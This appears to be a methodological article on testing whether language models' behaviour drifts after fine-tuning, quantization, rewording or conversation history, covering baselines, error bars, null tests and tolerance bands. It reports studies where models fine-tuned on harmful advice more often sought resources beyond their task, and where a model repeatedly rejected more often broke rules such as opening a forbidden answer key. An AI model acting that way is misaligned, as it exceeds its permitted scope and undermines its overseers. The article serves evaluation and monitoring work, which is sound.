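# Testing whether an AI system's behaviour is stable after a perturbation: baselines, sample sizes and drift thresholds

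## What a before-and-after behaviour test consists of

A before-and-after behaviour test checks whether an AI system still behaves as it did before a change. The tester gives the system a set of prompts and scores the answers, makes the change or waits for someone else to make it, then repeats the prompts and compares the two sets of scores. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers evaluate these models for safety before release but continue to alter them afterwards. Providers update a model without changing its name, businesses train it further on their own data, and users have conversations with it that no evaluator tried.

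*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two parties who would want such a test. One is a company that keeps training a model after it has passed its evaluations and wants to detect side effects. The other is a regulator that certified a model, can access it only through the provider's interface, and has to check that the public is still getting what it certified.

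### The procedure in order

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a before-and-after test that includes nearly every part. The experiment tested whether training a model on bad medical advice would change its behaviour on topics unrelated to medicine.

The tester begins by defining the system. Kaplan defined it by the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), its sampling settings, and whether it reasons in writing before it answers. The model's name alone is not enough, because the result can depend heavily on whether reasoning is switched on. After training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B shifted by 1.2 percentage points with reasoning on, which is indistinguishable from noise. With the same weights and reasoning off, it shifted by 30.4 points.

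The next component is a locked baseline, which records the configuration, prompts, scoring method, reference outputs and decision rule before anyone tests the altered system. Kaplan's main set of prompts consisted of 30 questions, each in six wordings, asking whether the model would take resources or access beyond what its task needed. The reference system was a copy of the model that Kaplan had trained on 6,000 *correct* medical answers. Comparing against that copy separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of further training. A company that only wants to know whether its product has changed, for whatever reason, would compare against the original model instead.

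The tester then applies the perturbation, a known change whose effect on behaviour is in question. Kaplan trained a second copy on harmful answers to the same 6,000 questions, with the same amount of training. Both copies then gave two independently sampled answers to every prompt.

Scoring turns each answer into a number. Kaplan had another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sort the replies into those that declined the extra resource, sought it or hedged. Declining counted as the aligned answer and scored 1, while the other replies scored 0. Drift is the difference between the two copies' rates of aligned answers. The copy with good medical training gave the aligned answer 96.6% of the time and the copy with harmful training 84.5%, a drift of −12.1 percentage points.

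The tester then applies the decision rule to that figure. A fall of 12 points, with an error range of about 8 to 17, is a fairly clear change. The results for milder doses of harmful advice are harder to judge. Kaplan had 5 points in mind as the bound for "no effect" when planning the experiments, but acknowledges not fixing it before measuring, so it is less convincing than a threshold set in advance.

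### One answer before and one answer after

Asking a question once before the change and once after it cannot show whether the system's behaviour has changed. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each answer is therefore a single draw from a distribution of possible answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that any difference between two such answers could be due to this randomness alone.

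Comparing one answer from before an update with one from after is an unreliable way to tell whether a model's behaviour has changed. If the model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, and the update leaves that rate the same, the two answers will still differ in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An update that cuts the refusal rate to 50% would go undetected half the time, because the two answers would still match.

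Real models are steadier than that on most prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B twenty times each and found that a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness) to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which greatly reduces variation but does not guarantee identical text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose answer changed from the 58th token onward only because the server processed it in a batch of eight.

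A before-and-after test should compare collections of answers. Rauba and colleagues draw the same number of answers before and after the change. They measure how similar the earlier answers are to one another and how similar the earlier answers are to the later ones, then take the difference between these two sets of similarities as the size of the effect. A simpler method is to score every answer and compare the average scores before and after the change.

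### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation may change the weights, the way the provider runs the model, the prompt, or the conversation before the prompt. What the baseline has to hold fixed depends on which of these changed.

**Changed weights.** The weights usually change through fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, as in Kaplan's medical experiment. Fine-tuning can affect behaviour on topics far from the training data, so Kaplan asked a model with medical training about power and resources. Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three models and found that their test could detect the change with hundreds of prompts.

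**Changed serving.** Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it less expensive to run. This alters the weights but is meant to leave behaviour unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compared quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the 16-bit original on 220 prompts. At 4 bits, answer quality stayed within 0.3 points of the original on a seven-point scale. At 3 bits, it fell by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so a tester who sampled only prose would have underestimated the loss on mathematics by about half.

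New hardware can also change a model's behaviour. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results for one set of weights under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with temperature at zero. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% at a common numerical precision, but it hardly varied at a higher precision.

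A **changed-input** test keeps the system the same and changes the wording of the prompt. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and in four rewordings, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. The average rate of unsafe answers varied little, between 8% and 13%. But 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewording.

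Four rewordings give a model four extra chances to fail, so some flips could have been due to chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by repeating the original wording five times on two of the models, and none of the 370 requests flipped. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in about 25% of its sets of five paraphrases. Its prompts are requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, where one would expect wording to matter more.

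The perturbation can be a change in the conversation history, because a long or hostile conversation can alter how a model answers its next prompt. A test that uses only fresh conversations would miss this effect. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask eight models for help with harmless tasks and grow steadily more abusive over five turns. None of the 384 replies at each of the first three turns ended the conversation permanently, but four did at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth.

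The insults also became harsher as the conversations grew longer, so Guey and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the history from that of the last message. A matched control deals with this problem better. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B seven times in a row, and in parallel conversations gave it seven neutral replies. They then gave the model a chance to break a rule, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time after the rejections and 49% after the neutral replies. Only the 16-percentage-point difference is drift due to the rejections, because the model misbehaved in nearly half the conversations without them.

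The conversation history used as a perturbation need not be hostile. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions at chosen points, asked their questions in each copy and then discarded it, so that the questions could not affect the original session. After one representative session, 17 of 23 models answered in a noticeably less assistant-like way than after filler text of the same length. The size of the effect is uncertain because, across a larger set of 57 sessions, it depended on which model did the scoring, and the combined result from two of the scorers was indistinguishable from zero. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracks models' internal activity instead of their answers, reports only slight drift in coding conversations and the most in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

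### During the perturbation and after it

Measuring behaviour while the perturbation is in place and measuring it after the perturbation is removed are separate experiments. A tester can undo a change to weights, serving or wording by reloading the old weights, restoring the old settings or returning to the old prompt. Removal is less clear in a conversation, because even if the user stops being hostile, the hostile messages remain in the text that the model processes before each reply. Only starting a new conversation removes them entirely. In the coding sessions of Ding and colleagues, even automatically condensing a long history left the drift about the same.

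Scores can climb steeply while the pressure lasts. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) repeatedly rejected the same Gemma model's answers to an impossible puzzle, and its average score for expressed frustration rose from 1.5 out of 10 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Jhaveri and colleagues ended their frustration tests with a neutral turn, and the frustration in the model's replies dropped almost to zero. But its scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings remained elevated, so whether the model had returned to normal depended on which measure was used.

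*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) reports that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety and that relaxation exercises then lowered it, though not to the baseline. Because the exercises were a further perturbation, this result shows that one text can partly offset the effect of another. It doesn't show whether the effect would have faded without them.

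### Standard errors, false alarms and misses

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, treats every evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. An invented example helps define the statistical terms for this noise. A tester gives a system the same 200 harmful requests before and after an update, collects one answer per request each time, and scores refusals as 1 and compliance as 0. The system refuses 180 requests (90%) before the update and 170 (85%) after it, so the measured drift is −5 percentage points.

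The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured figure and the one that an unlimited supply of similar prompts and answers would give. For a refusal rate *p* over *n* prompts it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 2.1 points before the update and 2.5 after. For a difference the two combine as √(2.1² + 2.5²), or about 3.3 points. (This treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Matching them prompt by prompt usually gives a smaller figure.)

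A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured drift, which here gives a range of −11.5 to +1.5 points. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true drift.

The *p-value*, 0.13 in the example, is the probability that an unchanged system would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. People often mistake it for the probability that the system is unchanged.

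By convention, testers report a change when the p-value is below 0.05. Reporting a change when nothing has changed is a *false alarm*, and at this threshold about one in twenty tests of an unchanged system will produce one. Kaplan's drift study found the same rate on the self-interest questions, where two of 40 comparisons of a model with itself had p-values below 0.05. Failing to report a real change is a *miss*. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a real change of a stated size, so a test with 80% power to detect a 5-point fall would miss such a fall one time in five.

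The 200-prompt test does far worse than that. If the update really had lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 85%, the test would have had 33% power and would have missed the fall two times out of three. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error, with these results for the same refusal rates:

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Power against a true 5-point fall |
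|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 points | −11.5 to +1.5 | 0.13 | 33% |
| 800 | 1.6 points | −8.2 to −1.8 | 0.002 | 86% |

Higher statistical power requires more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% difference between two AI agents takes nine runs of each agent for 80% power and fifteen for 95%.

### Has behaviour changed, and is the change small enough to accept?

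These are separate questions, and a test can answer one without answering the other. The 200-prompt test answers neither. Its interval includes zero, so the tester cannot claim a change. It also includes a fall of 11 points, which few people responsible for a safety feature would accept, so the tester cannot claim stability either. Reporting "no significant change, therefore stable" would be a mistake, because the fewer prompts the tester used, the easier that verdict would be to reach. Kaplan's quantization study likewise cautions that a result "not significantly different from zero" does not establish that two systems are equivalent.

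Very large samples have the opposite problem, because they can detect changes too small to matter. Suppose 20,000 prompts show refusals falling from 90% to 89%. The confidence interval runs from −1.6 to −0.4 points, so behaviour has almost certainly changed. Whether the change matters depends on the tolerance band, the range of drift that the tester decided beforehand to accept. If the band is ±5 points, this change is acceptable. Testers can formally show that drift lies inside the band with an equivalence test, as Kaplan did for the 4-bit model.

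No formula gives the width of the band. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises sizing an evaluation around the smallest change that would alter the decision at hand, which depends on who is deciding. For this reason, Richter and colleagues make the tolerance in their test adjustable. They suggest that a company monitoring its own model during development might set a wide tolerance, while a regulator might allow no change at all.

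## Fixing the baseline and measuring its own variation

Drift is the difference between two scores, so an error in the baseline distorts the result as much as an error in the later test. A tester who leaves part of the baseline unspecified can mistake a change in that part for a change in behaviour, or can define that part after seeing the results to get the preferred answer. Writing down the full baseline beforehand prevents both problems, but the baseline score is still inexact because it comes from a limited sample of answers.

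### What to record before the test

The record should give the exact model identifier and the date of every answer, because a provider can redirect a general model name to newer versions. In a study cited by Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through such a name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The baseline fixes both the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) and the access route, because the route often determines the system prompt. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same personal conflicts to four models through the programming interface (API) and through the consumer website. They counted how often a model told both parties to a conflict that they were not at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash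 did so in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website. A tester who took the DeepSeek baseline through the API and ran the later test on the website would measure a 39-point drop even if DeepSeek had changed nothing.

Command-line tools can change the baseline in a less obvious way, by adding text to the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted the requests these tools send and found that Claude's tool, in its default configuration, added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools to every question. Huang recommends sending requests directly to the API and recording every parameter.

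The tester should record the temperature, the limit on answer length and the reasoning level. Some products don't expose all of these settings. Klem and Peters, for instance, could not set a temperature for ChatGPT-5.3. In such cases, the record should say that the provider's default applied. Recording how much reasoning took place is also useful, because the requested level is a poor guide to it. When Huang requested low reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls.

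Testers need to store the exact text of each prompt, including spacing. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered versions of prompts, reports that realistic typing errors lowered accuracy on 1,172 multiple-choice questions by an average of 2.30 percentage points, and extra spaces by 0.34. Rewording instructions can have a larger effect. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three wordings of the same instructions for models acting as experimental subjects, and the score varied by up to 13.3 points between them.

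If another model does the scoring, the record should include that model's version, settings and instructions. When a scorer makes the same mistakes before and after the change, they tend to cancel, but a new scorer makes different mistakes. Kaplan's scorer gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice. A tester who keeps the full answers as well as the scores can later use a better scorer on the answers from before and after the change, as Kaplan did.

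Rules for exclusions and retries can change the result. Kaplan allowed Qwen3.5-9B 8,000 tokens per reply and, when the model used them all without answering, discarded the attempt and asked again up to three times. The original model almost never ran out. The copy trained on correct medical advice did so at least once on 30% of prompts, and the copy trained on harmful advice on 40%, so the rule affected the trained copies far more than the original. In another experiment, Kaplan cut off the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and had the model answer from there. A copy whose training was three-quarters harmful drifted 4.4 points under this rule, compared with an undetectable 1.2 under the retry rule. Drift may have been greater in the replies with the longest reasoning, though Kaplan treats this explanation as exploratory.

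The last items to fix in advance are the planned analysis and the tolerance band. Kaplan began with a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score showed no detectable drift, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. If nothing has changed, a tester who examines seven independent scores at the usual 5% threshold still has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁷), and the largest of several differences is likely to be an overestimate. Kaplan therefore wrote new self-interest questions for the main experiment, where the fall was 12 points. The tolerance band is set in advance because a tester who has already seen a 4-point fall can easily justify a 5-point limit.

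### Choosing what to compare against

The right reference depends on which cause the tester wants to isolate. For fine-tuning, the choice is between the original model and a copy trained on matched harmless data. Kaplan's results on harmful requests show how much this matters:

| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1% |
| After training on correct medical advice | 78.6% |
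| After training on harmful medical advice | 62.3% |

Harmful training lowered refusals by 24.8 points compared with the original model and by 16.3 points compared with the matched copy. The other 8.5 points also appeared after training on correct advice, so the harmful content can't be responsible for them. With only 35 requests, a difference of 8.5 points could be noise, but training on correct advice also lowered refusals by 19 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points on Qwen with reasoning off.

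Users of the resulting model would experience the whole 24.8-point fall, whatever its cause. Kaplan's advice to practitioners is to test all three versions.

The two sets of answers have to match closely. In Kaplan's second experiment, on financial advice, only the risky answers were available, so Kaplan had a different model write the prudent ones. The two sets were similar in length and tone, but differences in style may have contributed to the measured drift.

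Changes of wording raise the same problem. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The 14.9% alone is therefore not evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

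They then reanalysed an earlier study of medical triage, which had reported that models were sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only five of 120 tests against a neutral paraphrase showed a significant effect. All five involved emphatic language and the smaller of two Llama models.

A test of this kind needs a paraphrased prompt as a control, in addition to repeats of the original. Yang and colleagues asked each triage question ten times to measure run-to-run noise. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edited prompts changed the answers by more than that noise, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when measured against a paraphrase. The paraphrase also has to change about as much text as the edit does. As the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%, so comparing a one-word edit with a thoroughly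 rewritten prompt would make the edit look harmless.

The triage tests used 100 patient descriptions and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so they could have missed modest effects and don't prove that the models ignore gender. A paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning also makes a real effect harder to detect. With 4,472 professional biographies, the same method detected that changing a person's gender to female made Qwen3-32B slightly less inclined to call them a professor rather than a nurse.

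The neutral paraphrase is the right baseline for a claim about gender specifically, but a hospital that wants to know how often an irrelevant edit changes a diagnosis should use the 14.9% itself.

### Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour

Using a fixed model identifier avoids the most obvious kind of silent update. In documentation quoted by Huang, Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". It says it may still change the surrounding software that routes requests, filters unsafe ones and samples the answers, but describes the effects as minor.

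Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one such identifier in June and again in August 2026, using matched questions about moral dilemmas and the same access route. With reasoning off, a measure of how much the answer depended on which option came first roughly halved over seven weeks, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. A related measure, which compared asking whether the model approved with asking whether it opposed, was −0.273 both times. When Huang requested low reasoning, the model's reasoning text went from 279 characters to none. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care.

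The halving was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but two larger comparisons found drops of 41% to 48%. Huang could not identify the cause and found no notice of a change. A tester who tracked only the approve-or-oppose measure would have missed the drop.

This evidence covers one model over one summer, and other models were steadier. Huang also repeated identical prompts on three models after intervals of three days to four weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, but its average position on the dilemmas moved by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. Answer-by-answer agreement and average drift can therefore suggest very different levels of stability for the same system.

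### Stored answers or a fresh run of the old system

A tester can compare the altered system with answers stored before the change, or run the old system again beside the new one. Reusing stored answers is free, and it is the only option once a provider has withdrawn the old version. However, the measured drift will then include the effects of anything else that has changed since the answers were stored, such as the server or the software around the model.

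Running both systems on the same day and the same server removes those differences, which is why Kaplan served each original model side by side with its trained copies. But a fresh baseline can also hide a change that matters. If Huang had discarded the June answers and taken a new baseline in August, that baseline would already have included the shift since June, and the comparison would have missed it.

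If the old system is still available, the best design compares the new version with both the old system's stored answers and a fresh run of it. Suppose a model refused 90% of harmful requests in the spring, and in the autumn the old version refuses 87% and the new version 85%. Of the 5-point drop, 3 points come from changed conditions and 2 from the update. An evaluator who had only the stored answers would attribute all 5 points to the update, and one who had only the fresh run would see just the 2-point drop.

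In Huang's data, two sets of Sonnet 4.6 answers, one collected earlier through a command-line tool and the other later by direct request, differed by 0.057 on the measure of option order. The passage of time explained this difference, although the tool's extra text had seemed the obvious cause. Repeated measurements through the tool showed a shift of 0.091 over time in the same direction. The remaining effect of the access route was 0.034 in the opposite direction, which was indistinguishable from zero.

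When the old version of a hosted model is no longer available, the next best option is to repeat a small set of measurements. Huang advises collecting some matched answers again before combining data from different dates, and reporting how much they changed.

### The baseline score is an estimate

Outputs vary somewhat from run to run even at temperature zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to two models 20 or 30 times at that setting. For GPT-4o mini, accessed through its API, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24, or five to seven different answers per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, run locally, the average was 0.09, or two to three answers.

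Nicholson measured only wording, and a model can phrase a refusal seven ways and score 1 each time. The result shows that identical text is too much to expect, but not how much behaviour scores vary. Klem and Peters come closer to measuring that variation. They put each prompt to the consumer websites three times, in fresh conversations with the providers' own settings, and scored the replies for three kinds of flattery or softened criticism. All three replies received the same score in 75.8% of cases.

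Some variation always remains, so a baseline score has a standard error, just as the later score does. People often overlook this once a figure such as "refuses 90% of harmful requests" has appeared in a report, and they test later results against 90% as though it were exact.

Suppose the system has not changed, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single answer's score. The baseline averages *m* answers and the later test averages *n*. The variances of the two averages are σ²/*m* and σ²/*n*, and for independent samples the variance of the difference is their sum:

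σ²/*n* + σ²/*m* = (σ²/*n*)(1 + *n*/*m*)

A tester who treats the baseline as exact leaves out the second term and reports a change whenever the drift exceeds 1.96 × σ/√*n*. The true standard error is √(1 + *n*/*m*) times σ/√*n*, so this limit is only 1.96/√(1 + *n*/*m*) true standard errors from zero, and chance differences exceed it more than 5% of the time.

With equally large samples, *n*/*m* is 1 and the limit falls to 1.96/√2, or 1.39 standard errors. A normally distributed quantity falls outside that limit, in either direction, 17% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. With four times as many baseline answers, the limit is 1.96/√1.25, or 1.75 standard errors, and the false-alarm rate is 8%.

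The table applies this to a later test of 200 answers from a system that refuses 90% of the time. Treating the baseline as exact gives a limit of 4.2 points in every row. The last column gives the limit that would keep false alarms at 5%.

| Baseline answers | False-alarm rate if treated as exact | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 7.2 points |
| 200 | 17% | 5.9 points |
| 800 | 8% | 4.6 points |
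| 2,000 | 6% | 4.4 points |

The remedy is to include the standard errors of both scores, which costs nothing, and to collect a large baseline, which costs money only once. Using the same prompts both times removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Run-to-run noise still affects both scores, so it still has to be counted for both, and a large baseline still helps.

When a baseline is reused for many tests, its error shifts all their results in the same direction. Suppose the true refusal rate is 90% but the 200 baseline answers happened to give 93%. Later tests of the unchanged system will then show an average fall of 3 points, and about 29% of them will raise a false alarm under the 4.2-point limit. Even the correct 5.9-point limit will give false alarms in about 9% of tests, because its 5% rate is an average over all the baselines the tester might have drawn. Several alarms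 in a row against one small baseline are therefore weaker evidence of a change than they appear, and collecting more answers from the old system is a good first response.

### Null tests and positive controls

The formula covers only the sources of variation the tester thought of. A null test checks the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same unchanged system, using the same prompts, scorer and analysis as the real test. If more than about one in twenty null tests shows a change, the procedure has a source of noise that its error bars leave out. A positive control checks whether the procedure misses real changes by applying one that it should detect.

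Kaplan's drift study does both. It tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 30 self-interest questions, 30 questions about whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench.

Kaplan varied the share of medical training answers that were harmful to produce changes of known strength. Qwen was trained at eleven shares, from 0% to 100%, and Llama at four. Each training set with a higher share included all the harmful answers from the sets with lower shares.

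Every configuration answered every prompt twice, which provided the null tests. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating the 180 prompts as independent would generally have made the intervals too narrow.

The null tests came out as they should. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons. The interval excluded zero in 1 of 40 comparisons on accepting oversight and in none of 40 on harmful requests.

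Two false alarms in 40 null tests is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Pooling all the question sets gives three false alarms in 120 tests, which lowers the upper limit to about 7%. A team that runs five null tests and sees no alarms has learned very little, because a procedure with a 17% false-alarm rate would produce that result 39% of the time.

Null tests also miss any source of variation that stays constant between the two samples. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen had self-interest scores that differed by up to about 3 points between server instances (separate rented copies of the same setup). Some of the trained copies had run on different instances from their reference, so Kaplan cautions against reading differences of that size as drift. The evidence for a real server effect is marginal, because the intervals around the differences narrowly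 excluded zero, and included it once Kaplan set aside replies that took no position.

Null samples should differ in the same incidental ways as the samples in the real test. If the baseline comes from March and the later test from June, two null samples taken on one afternoon will understate the noise. Samples spread over several days and servers are better, though they still can't cover every incidental change that might occur in three months.

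Training adds random variation that can't be measured by repeating questions to one trained copy. Kaplan checked this variation by repeating some training runs on the same data from a different random starting point. Qwen's self-interest drift was −12.1 points in the first run and −12.4 in the second at the 100% dose, and −1.2 and −2.3 at the 75% dose. The agreement is reassuring, but Kaplan repeated only a few runs.

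The size of the change induced by a positive control matters, because a test could detect a large change and still miss a 5-point drift. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked the model whether the patient was male. On the smaller Llama model, the answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 points more than after a paraphrase. This shows that the method can detect a large change. They also tested a harmless edit that made the patient one year older. Four of their five measures found no effect on the answer about gender, and the fifth was borderline.

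A series of doses is more informative than a single dose. With reasoning on, Kaplan's test detected self-interest drift of 9 to 14 points in the copies with at least 90% harmful training and none in those with 75% or less. Trying only the 100% dose would not have revealed that the test, with reasoning on, passes models with a large share of harmful training. The most useful control has an effect close to the edge of the tolerance band, where the test has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable drift.

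### When to replace a baseline

A baseline eventually needs replacing because developers deliberately change how a model should behave, prompts leak into training data, and providers withdraw old models and scorers. Replacement is reasonable when someone has judged the new behaviour acceptable in its own right, not merely close to the old behaviour, or when part of the measuring procedure is no longer usable. In the second case, the tester should first run the old and new procedures on the same system to avoid mistaking a difference between prompts or scorers for drift. If only the scorer has changed, rescoring the stored answers is enough.

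Neither a failed test nor the passage of time is a reason to replace the baseline. Some teams make each release the baseline for the next, which lets slow drift accumulate without any test failing.

Suppose a model's refusal rate starts at 90% and falls by 1 point a month, and the tolerance band is ±5 points. Each month's true drift is well inside the band. With 800 answers in each sample, comparing each month with the previous one has only about a 10% chance of detecting any change. After a year the refusal rate is 78%, though the monthly reports were probably satisfactory. By the sixth month, the true drift had reached 6 points, which is outside the band, and a comparison with the original baseline would have had about a 95% chance of detecting a fall.

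Testers should keep the original baseline after adopting a new one, and report both the change since the last release and the total change since the last version that someone approved on its merits. The tolerance band should apply to both. If the original system is no longer available, testers can still compare against its stored answers, though possible differences in servers and surrounding software add uncertainty. Adding up the differences between successive releases is a poor substitute when each comes from fresh samples of both versions, because the sampling errors accumulate.

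## Sampling and scoring outputs after the perturbation

### Collecting the answers

The perturbed system should get exactly the prompts in the baseline record, unless the perturbation is a change in their wording. Each prompt goes into a fresh conversation so that the answer to one question doesn't become part of the input for the next. When the perturbation is a conversation history, the tester can ask each question in a separate copy of that history, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions.

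If both versions of the system are available, the tester should send each prompt to both, in random order, before moving on to the next prompt. Running the versions separately on the same day is not quite enough, because the server could change between a morning run and an afternoon one.

A tester needs to sample outputs at more than one time if the effect of the perturbation may fade. After a hostile exchange, for example, the tester might ask the questions immediately, after five neutral turns and after twenty, each time in a separate copy of the conversation. The tester needs to fix this schedule in advance, because otherwise they could stop once the scores look normal.

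The tester also needs a rule for replies that are hard to score, especially unfinished answers, which are the hardest. Retrying after a server error is harmless if the error is unrelated to the content. A refusal is the behaviour being measured when the request is harmful, but it needs its own category when the question is an ordinary medical one.

### Unfinished answers

A reasoning model's written reasoning and its answer usually share one token limit, so a model can use up the limit before it answers. Scoring such replies carelessly can reverse a result. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model often wrongly advised walking to a car wash and leaving the car behind. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to help, and the rate of wrong answers ranged from 45% to 95% across conditions. But of the 35 replies that did not commit to an answer, 31 had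 run out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every reply finished, the rate of wrong answers was 85% to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

Dropping unfinished answers also biases the result, because models don't run out of tokens on a random selection of prompts. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 8.6% of a set of mathematics problems. Its error rate was 31.2% when those problems were excluded and 37.1% when they were counted as errors. Tripling the token limit would not have solved this, since 37% of the unfinished answers would still have been incomplete.

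The bias is worse in a before-and-after test if the perturbation makes answers longer. Kaplan tested the original Qwen3.5-9B by putting 100 medical exchanges into the conversation before each question. When the exchanges contained correct advice, the model finished all 240 medical test questions and gave no harmful answers. When they contained harmful advice, it finished only 194 questions, again with no harmful answers. A tester who dropped the other 46 would report zero drift. Those 46 are 19% of the questions, so the true rate of harmful answers could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 19%. The lower completion rate is also a change in behaviour that users would notice.

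Reporting accuracy twice, with unfinished answers counted first as wrong and then as right, shows how much they could affect the result. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) does this for 92 unfinished answers out of 4,320. The two accuracy figures differ by 2.1 percentage points, so the unfinished answers can't change the accuracy much.

Another option is to raise the limit for both versions. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes a comparison in which 42 of 234 answers came back empty at 1,536 tokens. The affected questions were rerun in both conditions at 4,096 tokens, and the three that still lacked an answer in one condition were excluded from both. Switching reasoning off is more effective but changes the system under test. In *Same question, different history* (2026), it raised one model's completion rate from about 23% to 95%. In a stability test it could also change the verdict, as it did for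 Kaplan's medical copies.

An AI scorer can run out of tokens too. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) reports that one scorer hit its token limit in 63.3% of 2,000 judgments, yet the software still extracted a valid-looking score each time. Testers should check why each reply ended, for both the scorer and the system.

### Labels, ratings and distances

The simplest behaviour score is a yes-or-no label, such as 1 for declining extra resources and 0 for anything else, and its average is a rate that is easy to interpret. However, a reply can become more self-serving without changing its label, and some replies fit neither category. In Kaplan's drift study, some replies mistakenly treated the question as being about the user, but the scorer labelled them anyway. With those replies included, risky financial advice lowered Qwen's rate of aligned answers by 6.1 points compared with prudent advice,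 and the confidence interval excluded zero. Without them, the fall was 4.5 points and the interval included zero.

A graded rating can register partial changes. Kaplan had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rate stored replies from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). The ratings showed a small shift, which the yes-or-no labels had missed, in a Llama copy trained on correct advice. But an average rating is harder to interpret than a percentage. A fall of 0.6 in the average could mean that most replies became slightly worse, or that a tenth of them dropped from 7 to 1.

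The table compares the two scores on the self-interest questions. Each row compares a Qwen copy trained on harmful advice with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training, reasoning setting | Change in rate of aligned answers | Change in average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, reasoning on | −1.2 points | −0.02 |
| 100%, reasoning on | −12.1 points | −0.60 |
| 75%, reasoning off | −30.4 points | −1.74 |
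| 100%, reasoning off | −42.9 points | −2.28 |

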